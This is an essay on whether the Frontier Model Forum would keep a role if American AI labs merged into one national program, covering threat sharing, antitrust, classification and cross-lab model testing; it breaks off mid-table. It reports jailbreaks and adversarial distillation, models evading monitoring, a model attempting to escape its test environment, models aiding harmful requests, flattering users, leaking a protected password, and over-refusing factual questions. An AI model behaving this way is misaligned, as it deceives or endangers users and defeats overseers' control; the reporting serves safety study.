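# Whether an AI industry safety body keeps a role if rival labs merge into one national program

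## What an AI safety body does and what merging its members would mean

An AI safety body is an organisation that AI developers join and fund to cooperate on safety while competing on nearly everything else. The best-known example is the Frontier Model Forum, which four American companies founded in 2023. Through it they warn one another about weaknesses in their models, work out common safety practices and pay for research. This arrangement requires several developers, and a merger could leave only one. Politicians, commentators and even some executives have discussed bringing America's leading AI companies under state control, and the most extreme version of the idea is a single government project with no domestic rival. Almost nobody has written about what a body like the Forum would do in that case, so the answer has to draw on how the Forum works today and on the history of other industries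 that faced something similar, above all nuclear power.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023. In their joint announcement, which Google published as *Frontier Model Forum*, they promised to work on technical evaluations and benchmarks and to build a public library of solutions to support good industry practice. Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, called the new body a trade organisation and possibly "the first true A.I. lobby". The trade organisation label is accurate, since the Forum is a 501(c)(6), the American tax category for trade associations and business leagues, and is funded by its members' fees. But the Forum states in *Our mission* that it does not lobby. It does address the government fairly often, and its list of *Publications* includes five formal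 comments to federal bodies since September 2024 and testimony to a House subcommittee in June 2026.

Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in May 2024, when it described itself as the only industry-supported body devoted to the safety of frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. The Forum lists six members, Amazon, Meta and the four founders, and all are American companies.

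According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, a company that wants to join must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, publicly acknowledge that such models carry risks, publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks, and have review processes that can delay or suspend a release. It must also commit to funding the Forum's work for at least three years. For membership purposes, a frontier model is one that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, so a company that trails the leader by less than a year can still meet the capability requirement. The Forum chose this broad definition to bring in more contributors.

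Executive director Chris Meserole runs the organisation under a board of member representatives. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*, each company has one seat, and most representatives work on policy. Anthropic's is its head of global affairs, and OpenAI's is its head of national security policy.

The Forum has a small budget. It reported operating revenue of $2 million for the 2024 financial year and $3 million for 2025, with somewhat more than half of its spending going to programs. In 2024 it spent only about $1 million of its revenue, according to the tax filing posted on Siviq, a website that profiles non-profits. The annual report doesn't include a staff figure, but a budget this size cannot pay for many people. Most of the Forum's expertise therefore comes from engineers and policy staff employed by its members, and a merger would move those people.

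### Its three mandates

The Forum's three mandates are to identify best practices and support standards, to advance the science of AI safety, and to help people share information about it. These mandates depend to different degrees on rivalry between the members.

Most of the Forum's visible output comes from its work on practices and standards. Between October 2023 and July 2026 it published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports. One brief, from May 2025, describes an emerging industry consensus on a core biosafety threshold, the point at which a model's abilities in biology may call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. Another proposes sorting the results of biological safety tests into three tiers, with some made public, some shared with trusted experts and some kept private.

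The most recent example concerns jailbreaks, techniques that get a model past its safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports that the Forum has drafted a common scale for rating jailbreaks used in cyberattacks. An assessor scores each jailbreak from zero to three on four criteria: how much capability it adds beyond what an attacker could get elsewhere, how many kinds of attack it opens up, how easy it is to deploy, and how easy it is to find. Capability gain counts most, because a jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new matters little, however easy it is to use. The draft is open for comment until 21 December 2026, and the Forum advises against relying on it before then. Many companies and evaluators already have their own rating systems, but the Forum wants one that works across vendors, so that teams preparing fixes for different models can compare ratings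 directly. If the country had only one vendor, much of the reason for such a scale would disappear.

Research depends less on rivalry, because someone has to pay for it but the funders don't have to be competitors. The Forum supports the $12 million AI Safety Fund, which its four founding members and several philanthropies set up in late 2023. The Forum took over management of the fund after the Meridian Institute, which had been running it, announced in June 2025 that the institute was winding down. A first round of grants gave $4 million to 12 recipients, and a second, in November 2025, gave more than $5.2 million to 11. One grant supported the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that the non-profit SecureBio uses to measure whether a model can help troubleshoot practical problems in a virus laboratory. Another went to Nemesys Insights for a framework of about 1,000 prompts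 on bacterial threats.

Information sharing means that developers voluntarily share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. It is needed because the developers are rivals, and each knows things about its own models that the others do not. The members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum's stated mandate also covers sharing with government, academia and civil society.

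### What a national program would change

A national program is a single state-directed project that has absorbed a country's leading AI developers. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers an American version, in which the government centralises the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in one project under its direct control. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds human ability in all cognitive areas. She places this scenario at the extreme end of what a government might do and takes no position on whether it is likely or wise. She also quotes the 2024 report of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The Commission urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. Such a program would not require a merger, since the government could instead pay several companies to race. A national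 program as defined here changes ownership, command, staff, computing power and secrecy.

Ownership probably matters least for a safety body, though it gets most of the attention in public debate. Hastings-Woodhouse points to the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that allows the executive to compel companies to accept national defence contracts and to control the distribution of essential supplies. A government that used the act to take control of the necessary computing power could stop frontier training outside its own project without buying any shares. She adds that lawyers dispute whether this would work in practice, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts. As a milder precedent, President Biden's 2023 executive order used the act to make developers report safety-test results, until President Trump reversed the order in January 2025.

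Merging the labs would largely mean changing who controls their models. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, from June 2026, treats nationalization as a question of who has custody of a model, who may release it, who gets access and who makes the final decision. Each leading lab still decides most of these matters itself, under growing pressure from Washington. In a national program, one chain of command would decide them all.

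The labs' safety staff would merge too. Hastings-Woodhouse sketches a single safety and alignment team with a sub-team for each line of research, and the sub-teams could merge if one line looked especially promising. Keeping several lines of research would preserve some diversity of method, but it would not preserve peers, meaning other developers with comparable models and expertise who can understand and check one's work. Today, a Google researcher who finds a flaw in an OpenAI model is checking the work of a peer. In a merged program, that researcher and the OpenAI researchers would be colleagues with the same director, budget and deadline.

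A merger would also put computing power under state control, whether the state bought the large data centres or only decided who could use them. Nobody else in the country could then train a model good enough to serve as a comparison.

Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that developers may be unable to protect their trained models from theft by determined states without government help. That is one of the better reasons for centralising, but government help brings classification, which legally restricts information to people the government has cleared to see it. Her model for urgent warnings inside the project is CRITIC, a system that US agencies have used since 1959 to send intelligence alerts to the president and other top officials. A classified project would have trouble meeting the Forum's admission rules, which require members to publish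 their safety guidelines.

Under partial control, the government has power over AI developers, but they remain separate organisations. Examples include duties to report test results, early government access to new models, and public shareholdings. The practical test is whether a second management survives with its own models and experts. The Forum would still have members who could check one another if the state owned half of each leading company but left them separate. It would lose those members if the state gave one office control of every large training run, even if all the companies' shares stayed in private hands.

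### How close the United States is

No merger of American AI developers was under way in early December 2026. On 30 November Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each made a separate public appeal for limits on AI or for work with governments on them, and Microsoft's AI chief called for regulation the same week. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, reported no new laws in the eleven weeks since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had first called for oversight. His new proposals include independent audits and a government power to block training runs or releases. These would give the government fairly strong but partial control, and they assume that the companies stay separate. Anthropic has also just become harder to absorb, because a takeover would now involve public shareholders as well. It listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion,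 according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

Talk of nationalization has nonetheless become common, and it picked up early in 2026, when Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the company's refusal to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Alex Karp, chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, warned that the AI industry would be nationalized if it threatened white-collar jobs and snubbed the military. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he added that this "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory". Futurism reported both remarks. Altman's is more interesting because such a project would absorb his own company, but he was not proposing one.

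Since then, officials have mostly explored financial arrangements. *'It would make 'em rich'* (Hale, 2026) reported in June that President Trump was looking at government stakes in AI firms. In July, Altman floated the idea that leading AI companies give American sovereign funds 5 per cent of their equity, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders has argued for 50 per cent. In October, Trump put his director of national intelligence in charge of a new group that includes the vice-president and the treasury secretary, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). A committee of senior officials like this could one day direct a national program, but the labs have not merged so far.

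The journalist Spencer Ackerman argues for going much further. His *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) holds that a weapon of mass destruction cannot stay in the hands of a few oligarchs. A longer version, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), calls this a question of sovereignty. He wants the state to use the Defense Production Act to take the companies without paying for them. His evidence includes the fears of people inside the labs, such as Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. A risk of that size is a strong reason for public authority over the labs, but it does not show that one lab would be safer than six, which is the question that matters for the Forum.

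Adam Thierer made the opposite case in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, June 2026). He argues that markets show which ideas work, whereas under state ownership officials would choose the firms and the technical solutions. He prefers broad taxes and general regulation. His reasoning also applies to safety, because labs that try different safeguards give a body like the Forum something to compare. But he rejects "hard" nationalization (outright ownership) and "soft" nationalization (equity stakes or profit-sharing) on the same grounds, and the two would affect the Forum very differently, because equity stakes can leave all its members as separate companies.

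The Cairo Review judges that the United States is "not close to formal nationalization" and will more likely tighten its control in stages. This could happen faster if a model crosses a recognised danger threshold, regulators learn of a capability jump too late, the military comes to depend on frontier models, or there is a shock from abroad such as a Chinese breakthrough. The Cairo Review also holds that China has less need to seize its labs because it already has many ways to steer them. The danger threshold is the most important trigger, particularly if a lab itself admits that general release would be unsafe. Axios reported in November that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic already think this about their most powerful internal models. Neither company has adopted that view as its position, but it makes a merger harder to dismiss than it would be based on current law alone.

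### Two rival answers

One answer is that the Forum would have nothing left to do after a merger. Warnings between labs would become internal memos, and the program's management would set common standards. All six fee-paying members are American, so a program that absorbed them all would also end the Forum's income. Hastings-Woodhouse's design fits this answer. Her project has a board with binding authority, internal auditors and a separate team to monitor risk, and none of its seven safety features is an association of developers.

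Alternatively, the Forum's work could shift to new members and new tasks. Companies abroad and smaller companies at home would still build models, and the Forum's definition of a frontier model would make it easier for them to join. Because the definition sets its threshold by widely deployed models only, a secret national program would not raise that threshold, and developers who fall short today could meet it within a few years. Research grants could continue if philanthropies or the state paid for them, and the program's staff would need an outside group with which to discuss threats and standards.

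If the present members mainly contribute money and a meeting place, others could supply both, and $3 million a year would not be hard to replace. But if their main contribution is first-hand knowledge of the most capable models, the program would hold that knowledge after the merger, and a Forum of outsiders would have only what the program chose to release.

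## Sharing threat information when rivals have one owner

The members' first-hand knowledge matters most when they share threat information. The Forum has run a private exchange for this since March 2025. A merger would remove most of the developers' reasons for needing an intermediary, but classification would shut out people who now have some hope of joining the exchange.

### The 2025 agreement

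All members of the Frontier Model Forum signed its information-sharing agreement, which is voluntary and open only to them. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum spent about a year preparing it, working with the companies' experts and lawyers to settle what they could exchange and what legal protection they needed. The Forum also tested sharing with material that members were publishing anyway. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI issued reports on threats, the Forum helped to alert researchers at the other companies.

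The agreement lets members share only three kinds of information. Vulnerabilities are weaknesses that someone could exploit, such as a jailbreak or training data that an attacker has poisoned to corrupt the model. Threats are attempts to break into a model or manipulate it, so a company might pass on the name of a suspected attacker or the technical traces of an attack. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as developing biological weapons or mounting cyberattacks.

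Felstead (2025) pointed out in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that few details are public about how threat information passes between member companies, but the process can be roughly reconstructed from later Forum documents. Suppose that Anthropic finds a prompt that gets its model past a safeguard on virology. Its staff check that the finding fits one of the three categories, then send it through the Forum's confidential channel to the people at other member companies who build defences against that kind of misuse. Those people can try the prompt on their own models and close the gap if it works. The Forum has not explained whether every item goes to every member, or whether a sender can stay anonymous.

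Recipients may use the information only for safety or security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from May, lists nine permitted uses, including threat detection, model evaluation, better safeguards and repairs to a company's own systems. A company could therefore use a rival's jailbreak to generate training data that fixes the same flaw in its own model, but it could not use the information to make its product more attractive in general. This rule is probably hard to enforce, because an engineer who has learned what a rival's model can do will still know it when planning the next product.

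The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, published in February 2026, states that in the first year members shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, among other material. The Forum also used the exchange to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, requests that could serve either legitimate or harmful work in biology or cybersecurity. The May brief adds that the exchange led to concrete improvements at member companies. These are the Forum's claims about its own work, and it gave neither a count of items shared nor an example of an attack that a warning had stopped. It is reasonable to believe the channel works, but outsiders cannot tell how much the companies would lose without it.

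### Sharing, reporting and response

The May brief also distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting and incident response, which people often confuse with it. Information sharing is continuous, runs in several directions and is meant to prevent harm. Incident reporting is a formal, one-way notice to an authority that a defined event has happened, usually because the law requires it. Incident response is the urgent work of containing an incident and recovering from it, which the affected developer's own technical, legal and security teams normally lead.

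The Forum wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from mandatory reporting because companies share less when they expect to suffer for it. If telling peers about a near miss triggered a duty to report it to a regulator, a company's lawyers would advise it to keep quiet. The Forum therefore recommends voluntary channels for near misses and early warning signs that fall below the threshold for formal reports. Its members have an obvious interest in narrow reporting duties, so the recommendation deserves some suspicion, but the reasoning about incentives is plausible.

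A national program would blur the line between sharing and reporting, since the state would both own the developers and receive the reports. An engineer who told another division about a failure would be telling government staff. She would no longer have to worry about helping a competitor, but she might worry more about punishment, because the same leadership would control her career, her team's budget and any investigation. The program could protect people who report near misses, but only if its leaders chose to. At present, the separation between companies and government gives some of this protection without anyone having planned it.

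A merger would probably improve incident response. Today, when a jailbreak affects models from several companies, each company decides for itself how quickly to act. A single national program could withdraw all the affected models, or install the same repair in all of them, on the same day.

### The exchange on model copying

The best-documented use of the agreement is to detect outsiders who copy models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported on 6 April that the three companies were exchanging information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation. Distillation means training a new model on an older model's answers, and companies often do it with their own models to make smaller versions. In adversarial distillation, an outsider sends a huge number of queries to a company's model, in breach of its terms of service, and trains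 an imitation on the answers.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, which carries the report in full, adds that OpenAI confirmed its part in the exchange, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. In February Anthropic had accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying its model this way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google look for unusually large volumes of requests. This helps explain why they would pool what they see, since a copier who divides the work among all three could look like an ordinary heavy customer to each.

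Their motives were partly commercial. One person familiar with official estimates said that unauthorised distillation costs American labs billions of dollars in profit each year. There was also a safety argument. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* had argued six weeks earlier that a copy can reproduce a model's core capabilities without its safety measures. Both concerns can be sincere, but every participant stood to gain from catching the copiers, so the case is weak evidence that rivals would share a warning that embarrassed them or cost them sales.

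Even with that shared interest, the companies kept their exchange limited because they were unsure what antitrust guidance allowed, according to Bloomberg's sources. A merged program would not have this problem, and one security team could search the records of all its models. It might also have fewer copiers to find. If the program kept its best models from the public, outsiders could not query them, and a state determined to copy them would have to steal the models themselves.

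### Why rivals need an intermediary

Trade secrets are one obstacle to sharing threat information between rivals. A useful account of a jailbreak may have to explain how the safeguard works, and a warning about a dangerous capability may reveal what an unreleased model can do. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight of proposals to slow AI development jointly, lists trade secrets and intellectual property among the risks companies must manage when they coordinate. The Forum's confidentiality rules and limits on use address some of this worry.

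Companies also distrust one another. A company that admits a weakness gives its rivals something to tell customers, and it cannot be sure that they are being equally frank. Common rules help because every company gives and receives information on the same terms, but they are not always necessary. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models under a direct agreement. Felstead notes as a shortcoming that the tests covered only models already released to the public.

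Antitrust law is the obstacle that a merger would change most clearly. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements between separate parties that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output without examining their effects in detail. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. They would most likely judge an exchange of jailbreaks this way. An agreement to postpone a release because of what the exchange revealed would be much closer to a restriction on output.

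Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that in 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, considered properly designed sharing of technical cyber-threat information unlikely to raise concerns. This meant information such as threat signatures and defensive measures, not prices, costs, customers or strategic plans. Much of what Forum members exchange about vulnerabilities and threats is similar. Sharing information about capabilities of concern is legally riskier, because discussions of model capabilities and release timing are closer to what antitrust law prohibits. A warning that a company's next model can help design a pathogen may be the most valuable information members exchange for public safety, but it also tells competitors a good deal about that company's plans.

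The antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. According to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, they had issued no replacement after a public consultation that closed in May 2026. Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption for AI safety, though many wanted the agencies to explain what existing law allows.

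Such guidance would not stop private lawsuits. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes a complaint by AI users in Florida and California who accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of illegally agreeing to slow development. The complaint does not concern jailbreaks, but it gives company lawyers a reason to be cautious about any contact between labs. Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of antitrust action can deter cooperation, which fits what Bloomberg's sources said about distillation.

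### What one owner changes

The antitrust obstacle to sharing threat information could disappear on the day of the merger. Trade secrets would matter much less inside a national program, because no division would have its own market to protect. Distrust would fade more slowly, since people who had spent years competing would still have old loyalties and different ideas about safety.

The legal basis is *Copperweld v. Independence Tube*, a 1984 case about steel tubing. Copperweld had bought Regal Tube, whose former president then started a competitor. Copperweld sent a warning letter to the company that had agreed to supply his tubing mill, and it backed out. A jury found that Copperweld and Regal had conspired against the new business and awarded about $2.5 million, which the trial court tripled. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, holding that a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary cannot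 conspire with each other under Section 1, because they have a "complete unity of interest" and their agreement does not combine resources that previously served different purposes.

By the same reasoning, two divisions of one wholly owned AI enterprise could exchange jailbreaks, test results and even release dates without violating Section 1. They would not need the Forum's categories to keep their exchanges legal.

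Whether this covers a state program depends on how the government structures it. The Court ruled only on a private parent and its wholly owned subsidiary, and left open how the rule applies to partly owned companies. *Partial Ownership of Subsidiaries, Unity of Purpose, and Antitrust Liability*, an article by a University of Chicago law student, confirms that the rule is clear only for full ownership. Joint bodies can also fall outside it. CCBJ's *The Majority-Owned Venture* describes the later *American Needle* case, in which the Supreme Court refused to treat American football teams' shared licensing company as a single entity because it lacked unified decision-making.

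If the government bought the labs outright and put them under one management, the reasoning in *Copperweld* would fit well, although the Court did not consider a government owner. If it bought only a share of each lab and left their boards in place, a court would probably still see separate companies. If it gave orders to labs it did not own, *Copperweld* would be less helpful. But Felstead points out that companies do not violate antitrust law when they pause development because a law requires it, and an order to exchange information might protect them in the same way. Congress could also settle the matter in the statute creating the program.

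Some antitrust law would still apply. The Supreme Court stressed that the original acquisition is open to legal challenge and that the merged enterprise must still obey the rules against monopolisation. Section 1 would still cover information exchanges between outside companies, and might cover exchanges between one of them and the program, so the Forum's legal precautions would remain useful there.

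### Classification as the new barrier

The Forum's members currently keep information secret by agreement between companies, and they can decide to let more people in. The February update describes plans to do so, including a pilot with frontier developers outside the Forum and tools for the wider safety community that are too sensitive to publish. In a classified program, government officials would make these decisions, and an engineer who warned an outside colleague without permission could go to prison.

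Classification has already begun to affect this field without a merger. In June 2026 President Trump ordered three departments to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced models, according to a statement from the House Homeland Security Committee. The order also called for a voluntary framework to give the government early access to frontier models. If a company takes part, some results about its own model could be restricted to employees with security clearances.

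Classification would affect the three kinds of information differently. The program could release many threat warnings fairly easily, because the address of an attacker's server reveals little about the program's own models. Vulnerabilities would be harder to release. A jailbreak discovered inside the program might also work on commercial models, but warning their developers could show how the program's own safeguards fail. Capabilities of concern would be hardest to release, since a government running the program for military advantage would not want to announce what its newest model could do. Hospitals and power companies would then get little notice of attacks that such models might soon make possible.

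A national program would also need to receive warnings from outside. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that independent researchers who discover jailbreaks lack a safe and reliable way to tell the developers. A national program could set up one reporting office for all its models, which would be simpler than dealing with six companies. But a researcher without clearance might never learn whether the flaw was real or had been fixed, and would then have little reason to report another.

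Several groups already want to build other channels. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) argues for an AI threat fusion center, usually an office where different agencies pool their intelligence. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the Open Secure AI Alliance plans its own exchange. If the labs merged, these bodies would compete with the Forum to connect the national program with everyone else. Whichever body did this would need staff with security clearances who could rewrite secret findings as warnings that outsiders may legally read.

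### Counting the channels

A merger quickly reduces the number of pairs of developers that can exchange information. Each of *n* separate developers can exchange information with *n* − 1 others. Multiplying *n* by *n* − 1 counts every pair twice, so the number of pairs is *n*(*n* − 1)/2.

| Arrangement | Separate parties | Pairs |
|---|---:|---:|
| The Forum's six members today | 6 | 15 |
| Four members merge and two stay out | 3 | 3 |
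| All six merge and nobody else takes part | 1 | 0 |
| All six merge and four outside developers join | 5 | 10 |

If the Forum's four founders merged, Amazon and Meta would remain outside the program, and the three organizations would form three pairs that could share threat information. If all six members merged, the Forum would have no pairs to connect unless it recruited new members. Four recruits would bring the total to ten pairs, two-thirds of the present fifteen.

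That recovery is less impressive than it looks, because only four of the ten pairs would include the program. The other six would link outsiders who lacked first-hand knowledge of the strongest models. Sharing within a pair may also go only one way. Five parties have 20 possible routes from sender to receiver, and 16 would remain if the program accepted warnings but sent none. Yet no outsider would receive warnings from the developer that knew the most.

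Counting pairs of rival developers can also make a merger look worse than it is. The count would fall to zero, but former rivals might share information far more freely once they worked for the same employer. Today's 15 pairs also do not need 15 separate agreements, since the Forum connects all six members through one. It matters more whether someone who discovers a danger can reach the people able to act on it, and whether different developers notice different dangers. If the program replaced six families of models with one, its staff could warn one another instantly, but they would lose five independent sources of warnings.

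### Secrets inside one program

A defender of the Forum might reply that divisions of a single program would still hide failures from one another because they would compete for computing power, promotions and leadership's attention. A team that feared being absorbed into another, which Hastings-Woodhouse's design allows, would have a reason to play down its bad results. The "unity of interest" in *Copperweld* is a rule about legal liability and doesn't ensure that one division will tell another about an embarrassing test.

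Recent experience gives this reply some support, though it concerns slow discovery more than deliberate concealment. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents* describes investigations into cases where models bypassed safeguards, tried to avoid monitoring or otherwise behaved in ways evaluators would consider problematic. Many of the cases were not public, and Altman said OpenAI's own review was going more slowly than he would like. Part of the difficulty is the number of incidents to review. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5 per cent of runs in one set of deliberately adversarial tests. At that rate, 100,000 runs would produce 1,500 attempts to examine. A company with one owner can still not know what its models have done, and a program that combined six labs' testing would have even more to review.

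Staff inside a national program would still probably learn more about one another's failures than Forum members do now, especially about dangerous capabilities, where antitrust law and commercial secrecy restrict sharing most. Today, Google may lawfully keep a failure from OpenAI indefinitely unless a specific duty applies. The director of a national program could order every division to put its test records in a common database and punish those that refused. Some would still conceal things, but they would be breaking a rule, and an auditor with access to the records could catch them. However, a director who wanted to hide bad news could use the same authority to close the database, and there would be no rival lab that might discover the flaw independently and reveal it.

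## Whether one program can review itself

Today, many of the people best able to find a dangerous flaw in a lab's model work for its competitors. In a merged national program, they would work for the same director who might want to hide the flaw. Checking would fall to the program's own auditors and to outside experts who don't build frontier models. Both can do a good deal, but only if they have real access to the models and if the program's leaders cannot easily dismiss them, ignore them or cut off their funding.

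### The argument for keeping competitors

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argue in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a paper from the research group Forethought, that a merger would leave fewer people with both the technical skill to recognise malpractice at an AI lab and an incentive to expose it. A rival developer has both, because its engineers know how to train similar models and its sales may rise if a competitor's product turns out to be dangerous.

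A merger would also end competition to look safer. While several labs compete, each has reasons to examine the others' systems, to publish safety research that makes it look responsible, and to build safer products to the extent that customers want them and can tell the difference. Customers often can't, because someone who uses a chatbot for office work doesn't know whether it would also help design a pathogen. For the gravest dangers, this competition therefore works mainly through experts at other labs, who can test a developer's systems and embarrass it.

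Hadshar and Davidson discuss the danger of a secret loyalty, in which someone trains a model to serve a particular person or group while it appears to serve everyone. In a single project, fewer independent experts could notice this. Internal review is also least reliable here, because the reviewers may report to the person who benefits.

They qualify the argument in several ways. Teams inside one project might still race one another, which would preserve some pressure to cut corners and perhaps some motive to criticise. Government regulation could restrain companies that stay separate, so a merger might reduce dangerous racing by less than its supporters hope. A merged project could also have checks and balances, but they object that these would be a matter of policy, which leaders can reverse, whereas a company with competitors has to worry about its survival.

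Forethought published the work as a rough research note, and its firmest conclusion is that nobody should be confident about whether centralising would be good or bad. Hadshar and Davidson tentatively guess that it would be bad on balance because it would concentrate power. They might change their minds if regulation could not control racing between Western labs, or if the danger from misaligned AI outweighed the danger from concentrated power. They put the chance of disaster from misalignment below 10 per cent. A reader who thinks it is much higher has more reason both to welcome an end to racing and to want someone competent checking the one remaining lab.

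Their point about expertise does not depend on that overall conclusion. The loss from a merger here would depend on how much rivals check each other's work, and so far they have done little of that in public.

### What rival labs check today

In the fullest example, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and ran the same tests on its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company used the other's public developer API, and each relaxed some filters that would have interfered with the tests.

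For the most laborious part, Anthropic used a version of Claude as an automated auditor. Starting from 250 prompts, the auditor invented situations and played the other side of long conversations with the model under test. A second Claude then scored the transcripts, almost always without a label showing which model had produced them, and staff reviewed the results. The misuse scores came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. The tests measured what a model would try to do in contrived, difficult situations, but not how often such situations arise in ordinary use.

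OpenAI's o3 did as well as or better than Anthropic's own models overall, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse. When their standing instructions encouraged it, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with plainly harmful requests, including shopping for nuclear materials on the dark web and planning attacks on sporting events, and in most cases a direct request was enough. Nearly all the models flattered users too readily and sometimes encouraged users who appeared to be delusional.

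OpenAI (2025) published its half on the same day, 27 August. The Claude models were very good at protecting a hidden password, but they resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. In tests of factual accuracy they declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions, which avoided errors but made them less useful. A rival's test can also uncover odd behaviour. In one transcript, Opus 4 identified an attempt to extract a password, worked out that it should return nothing, and then revealed the password anyway.

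Anthropic deserves credit for reporting that a competitor's model was equal or superior to its own. Still, the scrutiny was gentle. Each company chose which tests to run, the two exchanged results before publication, and they examined only models already on sale. Anthropic could not use tests that required access to the private reasoning of OpenAI's models. OpenAI had developed some of its attack prompts against its own models, so they may have missed weaknesses specific to Claude. OpenAI valued some of the stranger scenarios but concluded that the problems Anthropic found generally matched its own existing research priorities.

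A merger need not destroy the technical benefit. Bowman and colleagues explain that designing these tests involves too many choices for any single team to explore. Two teams with the same employer could still surprise each other if the director kept them apart and let them develop different tools. Publication would be harder to preserve. In 2025 the public could read two sets of unflattering results about two companies' products, but in a national program one official could withhold both.

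The two companies later discussed a more formal arrangement, which The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* first reported in September 2026. According to AzerNEWS' *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic*, which relayed the report, each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models, and neither would have kept the other's data. It was unclear whether they had completed the deal before OpenAI's security incidents that summer. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, described the negotiations as ongoing. Either way, the deal excluded unreleased models, where an outside warning could prevent the most harm.

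In July 2026, Elon Musk proposed filling that gap by giving competitors a week or two of early access to each new model and having the leading companies hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety. The government would step in only if a company failed to deal with a problem someone had raised. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) noted in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* that members of the Frontier Model Forum do not share unreleased models with one another, and that Musk's company, xAI, is not a member.

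La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos* reported that Musk repeated the idea at a conference in Los Angeles in September. This time he named xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and added three or four leading Chinese companies. Each would let the others run a set of safety tests on its models before release. He compared the present system to marking one's own homework. He admitted that mutual testing might not be perfect and that his rivals had not agreed to it. Their reluctance is understandable, because early access would also show competitors what was about to be released.

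A merger would end relatively little checking, since rivals have published only one round of formal mutual testing, all of it on released models. It would also remove the commercial obstacle to Musk's plan. A former OpenAI team could examine a former Anthropic team's unfinished model, read its private reasoning and take longer than two weeks. But the testers would lose the freedom to publish, and their employer would no longer profit from finding a fault.

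### Safeguards inside a program

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes several internal bodies that could take over part of a rival's work. The four relevant here are a board with binding authority, an audit team, a separate risk-estimation team, and a channel for staff who dissent. Their independence would depend on who appoints them, who pays them and who can overrule them. She specifies some of these details, and the table gives the most likely arrangement for the rest.

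| Safeguard | Appointed by | Paid by | Who could overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | The president, with Senate approval | Congress | Congress, by changing the law |
| Internal audit | The government, if a special inspector general does the job | Congress | Program leaders, by ignoring its advice |
| Risk monitoring | Program leaders | The program | The board and program leaders, who make the decisions |
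| Dissent panel | Program leaders, perhaps from the audit staff | The program | Whoever hears the appeal |

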